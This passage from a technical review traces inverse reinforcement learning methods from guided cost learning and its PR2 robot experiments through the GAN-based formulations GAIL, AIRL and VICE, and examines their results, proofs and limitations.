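
Finn and colleagues then compared guided cost learning with relative entropy IRL and path integral IRL, the two earlier methods that estimate Z from a fixed set of samples. They used three tasks in the MuJoCo physics simulator.

| Task | State dimensions | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Steering a point around obstacles in two dimensions | 4 | 40, from 32 starting positions |
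| Reaching past obstacles with a three-link arm | 10 | 20, from 12 starting positions |
| Inserting a peg into a hole with a seven-joint arm | 26 | 20, from 16 starting conditions |

These counts come from the paper's appendix. The main text gives a range of 20 to 32 demonstrations, which is inconsistent with the 40 for navigation. The 32 may be the number of starting positions.

The navigation task has simple linear dynamics but a complicated cost. Peg insertion is the hardest task because the motion changes abruptly when the peg touches the table. Finn and colleagues also moved the hole around a 10 cm square between demonstrations. They measured how far the peg ended up from its target. The hole was 10 cm deep, so a final distance of more than 10 cm meant the peg had not gone in.

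The demonstrator in these tasks was a policy trained on a known cost. For peg insertion, this cost was

w d² + v log(d² + α),

where d is the distance between the peg's two tips and their target positions, and w, v and α are constants. The squared term pulls the peg in from far away but is almost flat near the target. The logarithm supplies the precision. For example, with w = v = 1, distances in metres and α = 10⁻⁵, moving the peg the last centimetre lowers the first term by 0.0001 and the second by 2.4. A cost that is only quadratic in the state cannot represent this function exactly.

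Relative entropy IRL and path integral IRL had only learned weighted sums of features, so Finn and colleagues extended both to neural network costs. Both methods need background samples, which came either from a random controller exploring around the starting state or from a linear-Gaussian controller fitted to the demonstrations. The fitted controller roughly follows the average demonstration and varies most where the demonstrations vary most. Guided cost learning started from the same two kinds of controller but collected five new trajectories after every policy update.

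The experiments tested each method from four starting states, with four runs of cost learning. Guided cost learning generally succeeded on harder tasks than the other two methods. Giving the older methods more samples usually did not help, as one would expect if the extra samples come from the same badly placed distribution. The comparison favored the older methods in one respect, because the sample counts left out the additional trajectories they needed to train a controller on the learned cost. On the other hand, the demonstrations came from the same kind of policy search that guided cost learning uses, so the learner could reproduce the expert's style of movement. This is less certain with a human expert.

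An ICML reviewer noticed that runs whose initial controller was fitted to the demonstrations seemed to vary less but converge to a higher cost than runs with a random initial controller. The published paper does not explain this. It may be because a controller fitted to the demonstrations produces few examples of bad behaviour, which leaves less data for learning what the cost function should penalise.

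Finn and colleagues also removed the two penalties on the shape of the cost, one at a time, in four settings of the reaching and peg tasks. The penalty favouring a locally constant rate of change improved performance in all four, and without it the robot failed to insert the peg. The penalty favouring a cost that falls along the demonstrations helped in three. Much of the method's success on the hardest task therefore depended on a smoothness assumption unrelated to estimating Z. Finn and colleagues do not state whether the older methods had the same penalties in simulation, but those methods also had them on the real robot.

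### Placing a dish and pouring almonds

The physical experiments used one seven-joint arm of a PR2 research robot. They compared guided cost learning with relative entropy IRL, the better of the two older methods in simulation. A person demonstrated each task by moving the arm by hand. The main text gives 25 to 30 demonstrations per task, while the appendix gives 20 for the dish task and 30 for pouring. Both methods started with a controller fitted to the demonstrations and used the same kind of neural network and the same penalties.

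In the dish task, the robot already held a plate and had to place it gently in a particular slot of a rack. The demonstrations covered nine positions along a 43 cm rack, and the robot learned at a tenth position among them. An attempt succeeded if the plate ended up unbroken in the correct slot.

In the pouring task, the robot had to carry a cup of almonds upright to a target cup and then pour the almonds in. The target cup was in a different place in each demonstration, within a 28 by 13 cm rectangle. For each test, Finn and colleagues put 15 almonds in the robot's cup and measured the percentage that landed in the target cup.

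The robot had to find the target cup with its camera, because the state did not include the cup's position. Finn and colleagues trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and reconstructs the image from them, on 3,000 frames from the demonstrations. It learned to track points in the image without any labels showing where the cup was. They kept two of these points and added their positions and velocities to the state, which brought it to 40 dimensions. The learned cost function then had to relate the points to pouring.

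| Task and type of cost | Method | Controller trained with the cost | New controller trained on the finished cost | Trajectories for learning the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dish, neural network | Relative entropy IRL | none | 0% | 100 |
| Dish, neural network | Guided cost learning | 100% | 100% | 90 |
| Pouring, affine | Relative entropy IRL | none | 0% | 150 |
| Pouring, affine | Guided cost learning | 0% | – | 120 |
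| Pouring, neural network | Relative entropy IRL | none | 10% | 150 and 150 |
| Pouring, neural network | Guided cost learning | 84.7% | 34% | 75 and 130 |

The two sample counts in the last rows are for two positions of the target cup, and the percentages are averages over both. The largest count for guided cost learning is 130 trajectories, or about 11 minutes of motion at five seconds each, excluding the time needed to reset the scene. The counts again exclude the trajectories each method needed to train a new controller on its finished cost.

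The most quoted comparison for pouring, 84.7 per cent for guided cost learning against 10 per cent for relative entropy IRL, is not quite like for like. Relative entropy IRL produces a cost but no controller, so its 10 per cent comes from a controller trained afterwards on a fixed cost. Guided cost learning scored 34 per cent when tested the same way. The better cost therefore raised the share of almonds poured from 10 to 34 per cent, and continuing to learn the cost while training the controller raised it to 84.7. The dish task does not have this problem, because guided cost learning scored 100 per cent both ways and relative entropy IRL scored 0.

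Each percentage is an average over ten attempts. The paper does not report how many times the learning was repeated, so we cannot tell how much the results would change if someone trained the robot again. Ten attempts are also too few to determine the exact success rates. A robot that places the plate correctly 80 per cent of the time would still succeed in all ten attempts about one time in nine. However, the difference between 0 and 100 per cent is too large to result from this kind of chance.

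The pouring score also doesn't show how the spills were spread across attempts. A score of 84.7 per cent equals 127 almonds out of 150, or nearly 13 per attempt. The robot may have spilled two or three almonds every time, or it may have poured perfectly on most attempts and missed the cup on one or two.

The affine cost uses the formula from the section on the algorithm with the raw state in place of the learned features, so it is quadratic in the state. It represents what a designer could learn with a weighted sum of simple features. It probably failed at pouring because such a cost is lowest where the quantities in the state are linearly related. It can favour tilting the cup steadily as the hand approaches the target, but that would spill the almonds on the way. Keeping the cup upright until the end and then tipping it requires a nonlinear relationship between the tilt and the hand's position,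 which a neural network can represent.

Finn and colleagues also tried to learn a cost from the camera's pixels, without the autoencoder, and failed. They point out that images from demonstrations can look very different from images of the robot's own attempts, especially when a person is guiding the arm. A network could then use these differences to assign low costs to the demonstrations without learning anything about pouring. They suggest borrowing computer vision methods that encourage a network to represent both sets of images in the same way.

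### The reviewers' objections

The ICML reviewer who asked about giving the older methods a non-linear cost also complained that the paper did not show which of its components were necessary, and suggested a robotics conference as a better venue. Another reviewer found the combination of components new and the experiments convincing, but admitted to not being an expert in the field.

The published experiments provide fairly good evidence on the question about non-linear costs. On the robot, relative entropy IRL failed even though it had the same kind of network and penalties as guided cost learning, and more samples, so the main difference was the adaptive sampling. The affine cost failed at pouring, which shows that the network mattered too.

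The evidence for the other components is narrower. Finn and colleagues tested the importance weights and the entropy term only on the point mass, where everything is Gaussian, and the two penalties only in simulation. They write that correct importance weights are "crucial for recovering the right cost function", but we don't know whether the robot would have placed the plate as well without them. It would have been useful to test a version without weights on simulated peg insertion, where trajectories have so many dimensions that a single weight may dominate the estimate.

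A second round of relative entropy IRL would also have been informative. One could train a controller on the learned cost, add its trajectories to the background samples, and fit the cost again. If this single correction had been enough for the dish task, the argument for interleaving the cost and controller updates would be that it saves robot time, not that it lets the method learn more.

The objection to the word "deep" remains unanswered. The published title still contains it, but the networks used on the real robot had only one hidden layer, with 64 units for the dish task and 80 for pouring. Finn and colleagues expected overfitting to be the main difficulty with larger networks.

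The reviewer who asked which components were necessary also wanted a scientific justification for keeping the policy, and confirmation on other problems. The published paper offers only the hypothesis that samples from a new situation improve the cost. The pouring results fit this hypothesis, but the dish results show no benefit because the finished cost already worked perfectly. The robot experiments therefore support the hypothesis on only one task, with two cup positions.

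### Why the learned cost works only locally

The drop from 84.7 to 34 per cent matters because people usually choose IRL over behavioural cloning to get a reusable objective. Finn and colleagues acknowledge that for complex robot skills, their learned costs tend to explain the demonstrations only locally and are hard to optimize again from scratch. They attribute this to the sampling distribution.

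The likelihood gradient directly changes the cost only on trajectories in the demonstrations or the background samples. Everywhere else, the network extrapolates the cost. In the pouring task, the background samples came from controllers that started near the average demonstration and improved from there. If none of them tipped the cup early, to the left of the target, the network may give this motion a low cost by accident.

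During learning, such an error tends to correct itself, because the controller's next trajectories reach the low-cost region and the following update raises their cost. Once the cost function is no longer updated, the error remains, and a new controller that finds the region will stay there and spill the almonds. Moving the target cup makes this more likely, because the new controller has to pass through states that the old samples did not cover.

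The final cost is therefore best understood as a record of corrections to one series of controllers. It can guide similar controllers in similar situations, as it did in the dish task, where the robot made the same short movement with the rack in new positions. It is weaker evidence of what the demonstrator wanted in general. None of the sample-based methods in the comparison, including the older ones, learned a good global cost for these tasks.

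Keeping the policy and discarding the cost is reasonable for a robot that has to pour almonds. But each new situation then requires learning the cost again with the demonstrations at hand, which is much less convenient than learning it once and reusing it. To remedy this, Finn and colleagues propose training policies in one new situation after another until the samples cover enough of the state space.

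### Learning from the robot's own successes

Later in 2016, Finn, Yu and colleagues applied guided cost learning to a related problem in *Generalizing Skills with Semi-Supervised Reinforcement Learning*. Researchers can often measure a robot's reward in a laboratory, for example with sensors that track every object, but this becomes impractical once the robot works elsewhere. The robot can still gather experience there, but without a reward signal. The paper calls settings with a measurable reward "labelled" and the rest "unlabelled".

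Semi-supervised skill generalization (S3G) first trains a policy by ordinary reinforcement learning in the labelled settings. It then records that policy's trajectories and uses them as demonstrations, so it needs none from humans. Finally, it runs guided cost learning in the unlabelled settings, where it learns a reward and a new policy together.

This arrangement also avoids the original method's need to approximate the density of the demonstrations by fitting a Gaussian, because they come from a policy whose action probabilities are known. S3G includes the demonstrations in the background samples from the start, because the estimate of Z has a high variance while the new policy has produced few trajectories. However, the paper defines each sample's weight using the density of the policy that produced it, without the averaging over controllers that guided cost learning uses to prevent extreme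 weights.

Finn and colleagues tested S3G on four simulated tasks, in which the unlabelled settings were harder or more varied than the labelled ones:

- A point robot had to get around an obstacle whose height rose from 0.2 to 0.5. The robot could not observe the height.
- A two-link arm had to reach a target while the range of possible arm masses grew, with the upper limit increasing a hundredfold.
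- The same kind of arm had to reach targets over a wider area, and it received the target's position only as a camera image.
- A cheetah-like robot had to jump over a wall in reduced gravity, and the wall's height rose from 0.2 to 0.5 m.

The experiments compared S3G with the original policy and with an "oracle", a policy trained with access to the true reward everywhere. The success rates below cover a range of conditions, including both kinds of setting.

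| Task | Original policy | S3G | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | 65% | 79% | 36% |
| Two-link arm, varying mass | 75% | above 80% | 80% |
| Two-link arm with camera | 69% | 92% | 100% |
| Cheetah jump | 56% | 79% | 86% |

S3G beat the original policy on every task. Reward regression is a more demanding comparison. It trains a network to predict the measured rewards, then uses the predictions in the unlabelled settings. It reached only 29 per cent on the obstacle task but 73 per cent on the cheetah jump, close to S3G's 79. S3G also did better on both arm tasks. Reward regression fits its network only to the labelled settings, whereas S3G keeps adjusting the reward as the new policy reaches unfamiliar states.

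In the harder obstacle task, S3G produced a much better policy than training on the true reward did, so the reward it learned must have been a different function. Finn and colleagues explain that the true reward gave too little guidance in this task. A reward can define success correctly and still be difficult to optimize, for instance if moving straight towards the goal leads the robot into the obstacle. The reward that S3G learned was easier to optimize because it came from trajectories that already went around the obstacle.

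The camera task partly succeeded where the PR2 experiments had failed, because the reward network received a raw 64-by-80-pixel image. But the image was available only at the first time step, and the network's visual layers were initialized from those of the original policy. The demonstrations also came from the same simulated arm, with no human hand in the images, so the visual mismatch that Finn and colleagues had described on the PR2 was largely absent. Fine-tuning the visual layers gave about the same performance as leaving them fixed.

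S3G used 200 to 600 trajectories in the labelled settings and another 300 to 1,400 in the unlabelled ones. The PR2 had needed 75 to 130 for each situation. S3G's numbers are larger partly because it trained one neural network policy for many situations. It first trained a separate linear-Gaussian controller for each starting position, then taught the network to imitate these controllers.

These results support the idea that experience in varied situations produces a more general policy. They are weaker evidence about the locality of the learned reward, because S3G learned the reward and the policy together in every task. The experiments did not include training a new policy on the finished reward, the test in which the PR2's pouring score fell to 34 per cent.

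## 2016 to 2019: the estimator rewritten as a classifier

In November 2016, Chelsea Finn, Paul Christiano, Pieter Abbeel and Sergey Levine showed in *A Connection between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* that training a classifier can replace the separate estimate of Z. The classifier learns to distinguish the expert's trajectories from the policy's. If it has the right form, training it also produces an importance-sampling estimate of Z and the gradient that guided cost learning uses to update the cost. The proof links guided cost learning to generative adversarial networks, a technique from 2014 that researchers have mostly used to generate images.

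### Generative adversarial networks

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two models that train against each other. The generator turns random noise into samples, such as pictures of faces. The discriminator receives either a generated sample or a real one and outputs D, the probability that its input is real. It learns by minimizing

L_D = −E_real[log D] − E_generated[log(1 − D)],

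which penalizes confident mistakes most heavily. The generator learns to produce samples that the discriminator takes for real ones.

In imitation learning, the demonstrations are the real data and the policy is the generator. Let p_E(τ) be the density of trajectory τ under the expert and q(τ) its density under the policy. The best possible discriminator is then

D*(τ) = p_E(τ) / [p_E(τ) + q(τ)].

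If the expert produces a trajectory three times as often as the policy does, D* is 0.75. Once the policy matches the expert, D* is 0.5 everywhere, so the discriminator does no better than chance.

### A discriminator that contains the policy's density

An ordinary discriminator has to learn this whole ratio from examples. But anyone who trains a policy can compute its action probabilities, so q(τ) needs no learning. Finn, Christiano and colleagues insert its known value and use the maximum-entropy model for the expert's density:

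D(τ) = [exp(−c(τ)) / Z] / [exp(−c(τ)) / Z + q(τ)].

Here Z is an adjustable number that training has to find. The log odds of the discriminator are

log [D / (1 − D)] = −c(τ) − log Z − log q(τ).

This is a standard binary classifier with −log Z as its bias, except that the program subtracts log q(τ) before converting the log odds into a probability.

The subtraction also removes the policy from what the discriminator has to learn. An ordinary discriminator must adjust whenever the policy changes, because its target depends on q. In the new form, the best cost satisfies exp(−c(τ))/Z = p_E(τ) for any policy. Finn, Christiano and colleagues suggest that this could make training more stable, but they ran no experiments to test it.

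### The proof

The first step is to find the best value of Z. The derivative of L_D with respect to log Z is E_E[1 − D] − E_q[D], where E_E is an average over the expert's trajectories. It is zero when

E_E[D] + E_q[D] = 1.

Let μ be an equal mixture of demonstrations and policy samples, and let μ̃(τ) = ½ exp(−c(τ))/Z + ½ q(τ) be the density that the discriminator implicitly assigns to this mixture. Since D equals exp(−c)/(2Zμ̃), the condition becomes

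Z = E_μ[exp(−c(τ)) / μ̃(τ)].

This is an importance-sampling estimate that includes the demonstrations among the background samples, as in guided cost learning. The robot experiments approximated the demonstrations' density with a fitted Gaussian, while this estimate uses the current model's density. Z appears on both sides of the equation, and training the bias solves for it.

Next comes the gradient with respect to the cost parameters:

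∇L_D = E_E[(1 − D)∇c] − E_q[D∇c] = E_E[∇c] − E_μ[(exp(−c) / (Zμ̃)) ∇c].

The sampled likelihood loss is E_E[c] + log E_μ[exp(−c)/μ̃]. Differentiating it with μ̃ held constant gives the same expression. This is correct because μ̃ describes the distribution the samples were drawn from, which does not change when the cost is later updated.

The last step concerns the policy. GAN researchers originally trained the generator to minimize E_q[log(1 − D)], but this provides little signal when the discriminator easily spots the generated samples, so they often minimize E_q[−log D] instead. The proof uses the sum of the two, which is the average log odds with the sign reversed:

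E_q[log(1 − D) − log D] = E_q[c(τ)] − H(q) + log Z.

Since Z stays fixed while the policy trains, the policy minimizes cost minus entropy, as it does in guided cost learning.

### Conditions for the equivalence

The proof matches the discriminator's gradient to that of an estimated likelihood, and the estimate can be wrong even with unlimited data. Take the three trajectories with costs 0, 1 and 2, a uniform policy, and the expert who chose them with frequencies 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. Solving for the discriminator's best Z gives 1.365, while the true partition function is 1.503. The gradients differ too:

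| Gradient for the cost of | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact likelihood | −0.165 | 0.155 | 0.010 |
| Discriminator | −0.073 | 0.072 | 0.001 |

The discriminator's gradient changes the costs in the right directions, but it is less than half as large as the exact gradient. The error comes from using the model's density for demonstrations that the model does not yet fit. It shrinks as the fit improves, and both gradients are zero once the model matches the expert, so they lead to the same cost.

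In exchange, the weights exp(−c)/μ̃ never exceed 2Z, because half of μ̃ is the model's own density. One outlying trajectory therefore cannot dominate the estimate as it can when the denominator is the policy's density alone. A poor sampler is still uninformative, however. If the policy's trajectories look nothing like the expert's, D is close to 1 on every demonstration and close to 0 on every policy sample, so both parts of the gradient almost vanish.

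The equivalence also requires Z to be at its optimal value when the cost changes, which a program that updates the bias and the cost together only approximates. The simple form of the trajectory model requires deterministic dynamics. According to the blog post *A Discussion on GAN-based IRL Methods*, the model also fits an optimal expert only if future rewards count as much as present ones.

Most image generators don't meet a more basic condition, which is that the density of their samples can be computed. Finn, Christiano and colleagues describe a similar image model by Kim and Bengio that had to leave out the importance weights for this reason. Without these weights, its estimate of Z is biased until the generator samples correctly from the model. Finn and colleagues had rejected leaving out the weights in their work on robots.

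When the density is available, behavioural cloning is an alternative: it trains the policy directly to make the demonstrations probable. Finn, Christiano and colleagues argue that the adversarial route can still produce better behaviour if the policy is too simple to match the expert. For example, if the demonstrations pass an obstacle on both sides, a Gaussian policy fitted directly to them would spread over the obstacle, whereas a policy trained with the mode-seeking objective tends to pass on one side.

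### Noise-contrastive estimation

Statisticians already had a classifier of this kind in noise-contrastive estimation, which Michael Gutmann and Aapo Hyvärinen proposed in 2010 for models whose normalizing constant Z is unknown. The method draws noise from a distribution with a known density and trains a classifier to separate the noise from the data. The classifier's log odds are the model's log density minus the noise's, and log Z is one more parameter to fit. With a fixed policy and equal numbers of demonstrations and policy samples, training the special discriminator is exactly this method. The adversarial version also trains the policy, which serves as the noise distribution.

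The Gaussian example with 100 independent steps shows why the noise is trained. If the policy's mean is off by one standard deviation at every step, the best classifier makes about three mistakes in ten million trajectories. Many wrong costs would also classify all the available trajectories correctly, so it is hard to tell from the data which cost is right. If the mean is off by only 0.3 standard deviations, the best classifier is right 93 per cent of the time, and its mistakes carry information about the cost. Training the policy to fool the discriminator therefore serves the same purpose as the adaptive sampling in guided cost learning.

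### GAIL: a policy without a cost

Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon had already applied a GAN to imitation in 2016, in generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL). Their discriminator is an ordinary network that classifies individual state-action pairs without using the policy's density. The policy receives a reward for actions that the discriminator classifies as the expert's. After training, the user keeps the policy and discards the discriminator.

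The discriminator is useless as a cost because it only measures the remaining difference between the policy and the expert. When the policy imitates the expert perfectly, the discriminator outputs 0.5 for every state and action, so a new robot trained on that output would receive the same score whatever it did. Finn, Christiano and colleagues describe the cost as implicit in the discriminator during training, but one cannot extract it without the density term.

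This does not matter to someone who only wants to reproduce the demonstrated behaviour. GAIL also avoids comparing whole trajectories, so it gets many training examples from each demonstration. The next method kept this advantage and used a discriminator that lets users extract a reward.

### AIRL: classifying single steps

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, named the trajectory-level discriminator GAN-GCL and reported what they believed to be its first experimental test. They also proposed an alternative, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which classifies one step at a time:

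D(s, a) = exp(f(s, a)) / [exp(f(s, a)) + π(a|s)].

Here π(a|s) is the policy's probability of action a in state s, and f is a learned function in which higher values are better.

Short inputs help by making the classification harder. With a shift of 0.3 at each step in the Gaussian example, the best classifier is right 93 per cent of the time on whole trajectories but only 56 per cent on single steps. Expert and policy steps overlap heavily even when the policy is still fairly poor. Short inputs also provide more training examples. If each of 50 demonstrations lasts 100 steps, a trajectory discriminator has 50 expert examples and a single-step discriminator has 5,000, though neighbouring steps are not independent.

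AIRL trains the policy on the reward log D − log(1 − D), which equals f(s, a) − log π(a|s). Its sum over a trajectory is the learned reward plus a bonus for randomness. The AIRL paper's background section gives this formula with the wrong sign, but the algorithm uses the correct one.

To see what f learns, suppose training succeeds and the policy matches the expert. The best D is then one half everywhere, so exp(f(s, a)) must equal the expert's action probability. For an expert who follows the maximum-entropy model on a road map, the backward calculation of Ziebart and colleagues gave that probability as exp(−c(s, a)) Z_{s′} / Z_s. Taking logarithms,

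f(s, a) = log π_E(a|s) = −c(s, a) + log Z_{s′} − log Z_s.

Reinforcement-learning researchers call log Z_s the value of state s and write it V(s). The right-hand side is then the reward for the action, plus the value of the next state, minus the value of the current one. This is the advantage, which measures how good an action is compared with the value of the state.

The formula also explains why the expert policy needs to be stochastic in practice. If an expert always takes the same action, every other action has a probability of zero, whose logarithm is minus infinity. The documentation page *Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning (AIRL)*, from the open-source software library imitation, lists this requirement.

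Classifying single steps weakens the link with maximum likelihood. Like the simplified weights in DI-engine's code, the discriminator ignores how often the policy reaches each state. Fu and colleagues prove that the discriminator's gradient matches the likelihood gradient when the policy is already optimal for the current reward. Earlier in training, the match is only approximate. The trajectory weights of guided cost learning correct for the policy not yet being optimal, but they have much higher variance.

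### Separating the reward from the dynamics

The advantage is enough to reproduce the expert's behaviour, but it transfers poorly as a reward to other environments. Suppose a driver at a junction can turn left into a slow street with a cost of 3 or right into a fast street with a cost of 1, and both lead to the destination. The model gives the left turn a probability of 0.119 and the right turn 0.881, so f is −2.13 for left and −0.13 for right. If the city then rebuilds the junction so that the left turn leads to the fast street, f still favours turning right, because it encodes which turn was good on the old map and nothing about the streets themselves.

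Fu and colleagues call such a reward entangled with the dynamics. It differs from the true reward by potential shaping, which changes no optimal behaviour as long as the dynamics stay the same. To separate the two parts, they give f a particular structure:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

The network g is the reward, h is a shaping term, and γ is a discount factor of at most 1 that makes later rewards count for less. After training, the user keeps g and discards h.

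In the junction example with γ = 1, let g be 0 at the junction, −3 in the slow street and −1 in the fast one. Let h be the value of each state, which is −0.87 at the junction and equal to g in each street. The formula then gives 0 − 3 + 0.87 = −2.13 for turning left and 0 − 1 + 0.87 = −0.13 for turning right, as required. On the rebuilt map, g is still higher in the fast street, so a driver who optimizes it learns to turn left.

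When γ is 1, h therefore learns log Z_s up to a constant. In AIRL, this network represents a partition function for every state, as the backward calculation of Ziebart and colleagues did, whereas guided cost learning estimates a single partition function for whole trajectories.

This separation works only if g cannot depend on the action. If it could, the discriminator would classify just as well with g equal to the whole advantage and h equal to zero. Fu and colleagues prove that g recovers the true reward up to a constant if the true reward depends only on the state, the dynamics are deterministic and training reaches the optimum. The proof also requires that chains of links join every pair of states, where two states are linked if some third state can lead to either of them in one step. Without these links, the data would not determine the values of h in one part of the state space relative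 to another, so g could still contain some shaping.

Fu and colleagues first tested AIRL on small random problems with 16 states and four actions, in which only state 0 gave a reward. AIRL recovered the true reward up to a constant when g depended only on the state, but learned a shaped advantage when g could also depend on the action. They then changed the transition probabilities and trained new policies with each learned reward. The state-only reward led to optimal behaviour, while the other led to behaviour only slightly better than random.

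### Scores on four standard tasks

In *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fu and colleagues compared GAN-GCL, GAIL and AIRL on four simulated control tasks. Each method received 50 demonstrations from a policy trained on the true reward, and all used trust region policy optimization (TRPO) as the policy optimizer. The scores are averages over five runs, and higher is better.

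| Method | Pendulum | Ant | Swimmer | Half-Cheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random policy | −654.5 | −108.1 | −11.5 | −988.4 |
| GAN-GCL | −261.5 | 460.6 | −10.6 | −670.7 |
| GAIL | −226.0 | 1358.7 | 140.2 | 1642.8 |
| AIRL | −204.7 | 1238.6 | 139.1 | 1839.8 |
| AIRL, state-only reward | −221.5 | 1089.3 | 136.4 | 891.9 |
| Expert | −179.6 | 1537.9 | 141.1 | 1811.2 |

On a scale from 0 for the random policy to 100 for the expert, GAN-GCL scored 83 on the pendulum, 35 on the ant, 11 on the half-cheetah and 1 on the swimmer. AIRL scored between 82 and 101, and GAIL between 89 and 99. Fu and colleagues consider the difference between AIRL and GAIL negligible, so AIRL recovered both a reward and a policy with almost no loss in performance on these tasks.

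The state-only version did noticeably worse on the half-cheetah. This may be because a reward that depends only on the state cannot represent a preference about actions, such as avoiding large torques. A user who wants the reward to work under new dynamics may therefore have to accept a poorer imitation of the original behaviour.

### Did whole trajectories cause GAN-GCL's poor scores?

Fu and colleagues blame the trajectory discriminator, which they say overfits easily and gives the policy a poor learning signal. Le Pelletier de Woillemont, Labory and Corruble (2023), however, write in *Adversarial Imitation Learning On Aggregated Data* that the AIRL paper tested GAN-GCL on state-action pairs and that nobody had tested it on trajectories. If they were right, the table would contain no evidence about whole trajectories.

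The AIRL paper contradicts them. It describes the failed method as "a discriminator trained over trajectories" and calls its formulation trajectory-centric. The confusion may have arisen because Fu and colleagues also discuss converting the GAN-GCL discriminator directly to single steps. But they describe that conversion as efficient for imitation and object only to its entangled reward, so it cannot be the method that scored so badly at imitation. The library *Implementations for imitation learning / IRL algorithms in RLLAB* includes guided cost learning in its GAN form, but its description does not specify the discriminator's input. Unless the code differed from the paper's description, the tested version classified whole trajectories.

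The results don't establish that using whole trajectories caused GAN-GCL's failure, because the methods also differed in other ways. GAN-GCL's discriminator was a network with two layers of 32 units. AIRL used a linear function for g and a two-layer network for h, so its better scores could partly reflect its structure. GAIL's discriminator had the same kind of network as GAN-GCL's and succeeded by classifying single steps, but it also left out the policy's density. The simplest explanation for all three results is that single steps are easier to learn from. A direct test would run the single-step discriminator with GAN-GCL's network and no shaping term, but the published table doesn't include this test.

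The scores are also weak evidence about guided cost learning as Finn and colleagues had used it on the PR2. GAN-GCL is the same estimator in theory, but nearly everything around it had changed in the experiments where it failed. The description of these experiments mentions no linear-Gaussian controllers, fitted dynamics model or penalties on the shape of the cost. For three of the four tasks, every TRPO update also used 10,000 time steps, about as many as the PR2 needed to learn to pour almonds into a cup at one position.

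To imitate the different ways people play a video game, Le Pelletier de Woillemont and colleagues still compared whole episodes, but gave the discriminator only a few summary numbers for each one. For a vehicle, these might be its average speed and how often it braked. They estimated the policy's density over these numbers from its earlier episodes and inserted it into the discriminator, as in GAN-GCL. This avoids multiplying action probabilities over every step, so small mismatches no longer compound in the same way. However, the discriminator cannot distinguish two very different motions that have the same summary numbers.

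### Transfer to a new maze and a damaged robot

Fu and colleagues then tested whether the learned rewards still worked after the environment changed. In the first task, a point had to go left around a wall to reach a goal. For the test, they moved the wall so that the point had to go right. In the second, a four-legged "ant" robot learned to run, and for the test they disabled and shrank its two front legs. They trained a new policy on each learned reward in the changed environment. GAIL provides no reusable reward, so they ran its old policy unchanged.

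| Method | Maze | Ant with disabled legs |
|---|---|---|
| GAN-GCL, state-action reward | −40.2 | −44.8 |
| GAN-GCL, state-only reward | −41.8 | −43.4 |
| AIRL, state-action reward | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| AIRL, state-only reward | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| GAIL, old policy | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| Training on the true reward | −8.45 | 315.5 |

Only AIRL with a state-only reward succeeded in both tasks. In the maze, it performed almost as well as training on the true reward. The other learned rewards favored the point's old path, which the wall now blocked. The damaged ant could not use its old gait, and the project page by Fu and colleagues shows it turning around and crawling backwards. The demonstrations did not include this movement, so the reward must have captured something about the goal of moving forwards.

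The ant still scored only 41 per cent as much as one trained on the true reward. A single test cannot show whether the learned reward was inaccurate or merely hard to optimize. GAN-GCL's failure is also weak evidence about transfer, because the method had not learned the original tasks well. The fairest comparison is between the two versions of AIRL, which differ only in whether the reward can depend on the action. In both tasks, this comparison supports the argument about entangled rewards.

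Fu and colleagues also ran into the problem that had limited the cost learned for the PR2's pouring task. A reward trained alongside a policy can stop penalizing the mistakes of earlier versions of that policy, so a new policy trained on it from scratch may repeat them. To reduce this problem, they kept samples from the previous 20 rounds as negative examples for the discriminator in both AIRL and GAN-GCL.

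### Learning from examples of success

AIRL still requires demonstrations of the whole behaviour. In 2018, Justin Fu, Avi Singh and colleagues relaxed this requirement with variational inverse control with events (VICE). The user supplies examples of the desired outcome, such as pictures of a finished arrangement, and need not show how to reach it. A discriminator with the same form as AIRL's, including the policy's action probability, learns to distinguish these outcomes from the states the policy visits. The policy is then trained to make the desired outcome likely.

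VICE keeps training its success classifier as the policy learns, adding the policy's latest states to the negative examples. If the classifier were instead trained once, on pictures of success and failure, and its output used as a fixed reward, the policy would tend to find states that the classifier scores highly but that are not successes. In VICE, such a state soon becomes a negative example. Guided cost learning corrects its cost function in the same way.

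Singh and colleagues applied the approach to a real robot arm in 2019. The robot learned from camera images to arrange objects, place a book on a shelf and drape a cloth, with one to four hours of practice per task. Occasionally it showed a person an image from its attempts, and the person indicated whether the task was complete. These answers gave the classifier correct labels for the states that the policy was reaching.

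Unlike the PR2's demonstration images, a picture of a finished arrangement need not contain a person, so the visual mismatch is easier to avoid. But the examples describe only the end of the task. A picture of a plate in the correct slot of the dish rack would show the robot where the plate belongs, but not how gently to put it there.

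## 2021 and 2022: random dynamics and which cost is recovered

Guided cost learning assumes that a trajectory's cost alone determines its probability, exp(−c(τ)) / Z. This is correct if an action always has the same result in the same state, because the demonstrator then chooses the whole trajectory by choosing the actions. The assumption fails if the plate sometimes slips, because the demonstrator doesn't choose whether it slips. Gleave and Toyer's primer and a 2021 paper on identifiability examined how this affects the learned cost. Both used a model for random dynamics that predates guided cost learning.

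### A model in which the demonstrator chooses only the actions

That model comes from Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*. People in a random environment learn the result of an action only after taking it, so future states cannot influence earlier actions. The model therefore maximizes causal entropy, which adds up the uncertainty of each action given only what the demonstrator knows at the time. The entropy of whole trajectories has a second part:

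entropy of trajectories = causal entropy + entropy of the transitions.

Gleave and Toyer point out that maximizing trajectory entropy favours actions with uncertain results. Suppose two actions cost the same, but one has a certain result and the other's result depends on a coin toss. Maximizing trajectory entropy gives the second action a probability of two thirds, because it leads to two of the three possible trajectories. Maximizing causal entropy gives each action a probability of one half.

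The causal model has a backward recursion like the one for road maps. Writing V(s) for the value of a state,

Q(s, a) = −c(s, a) + E[V(s′)],  V(s) = log Σ_a exp Q(s, a),

and the probability of an action is π(a|s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)). The average E[V(s′)] uses the true transition probabilities. If the dynamics are deterministic, there is only one possible s′, and exp V(s) is the Z_s of the road map. Multiplying the action probabilities along a trajectory then cancels every intermediate value, since each step adds the V(s′) that the next step subtracts. What remains is

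p(τ) = exp(−c(τ)) / exp(V(s₀)).

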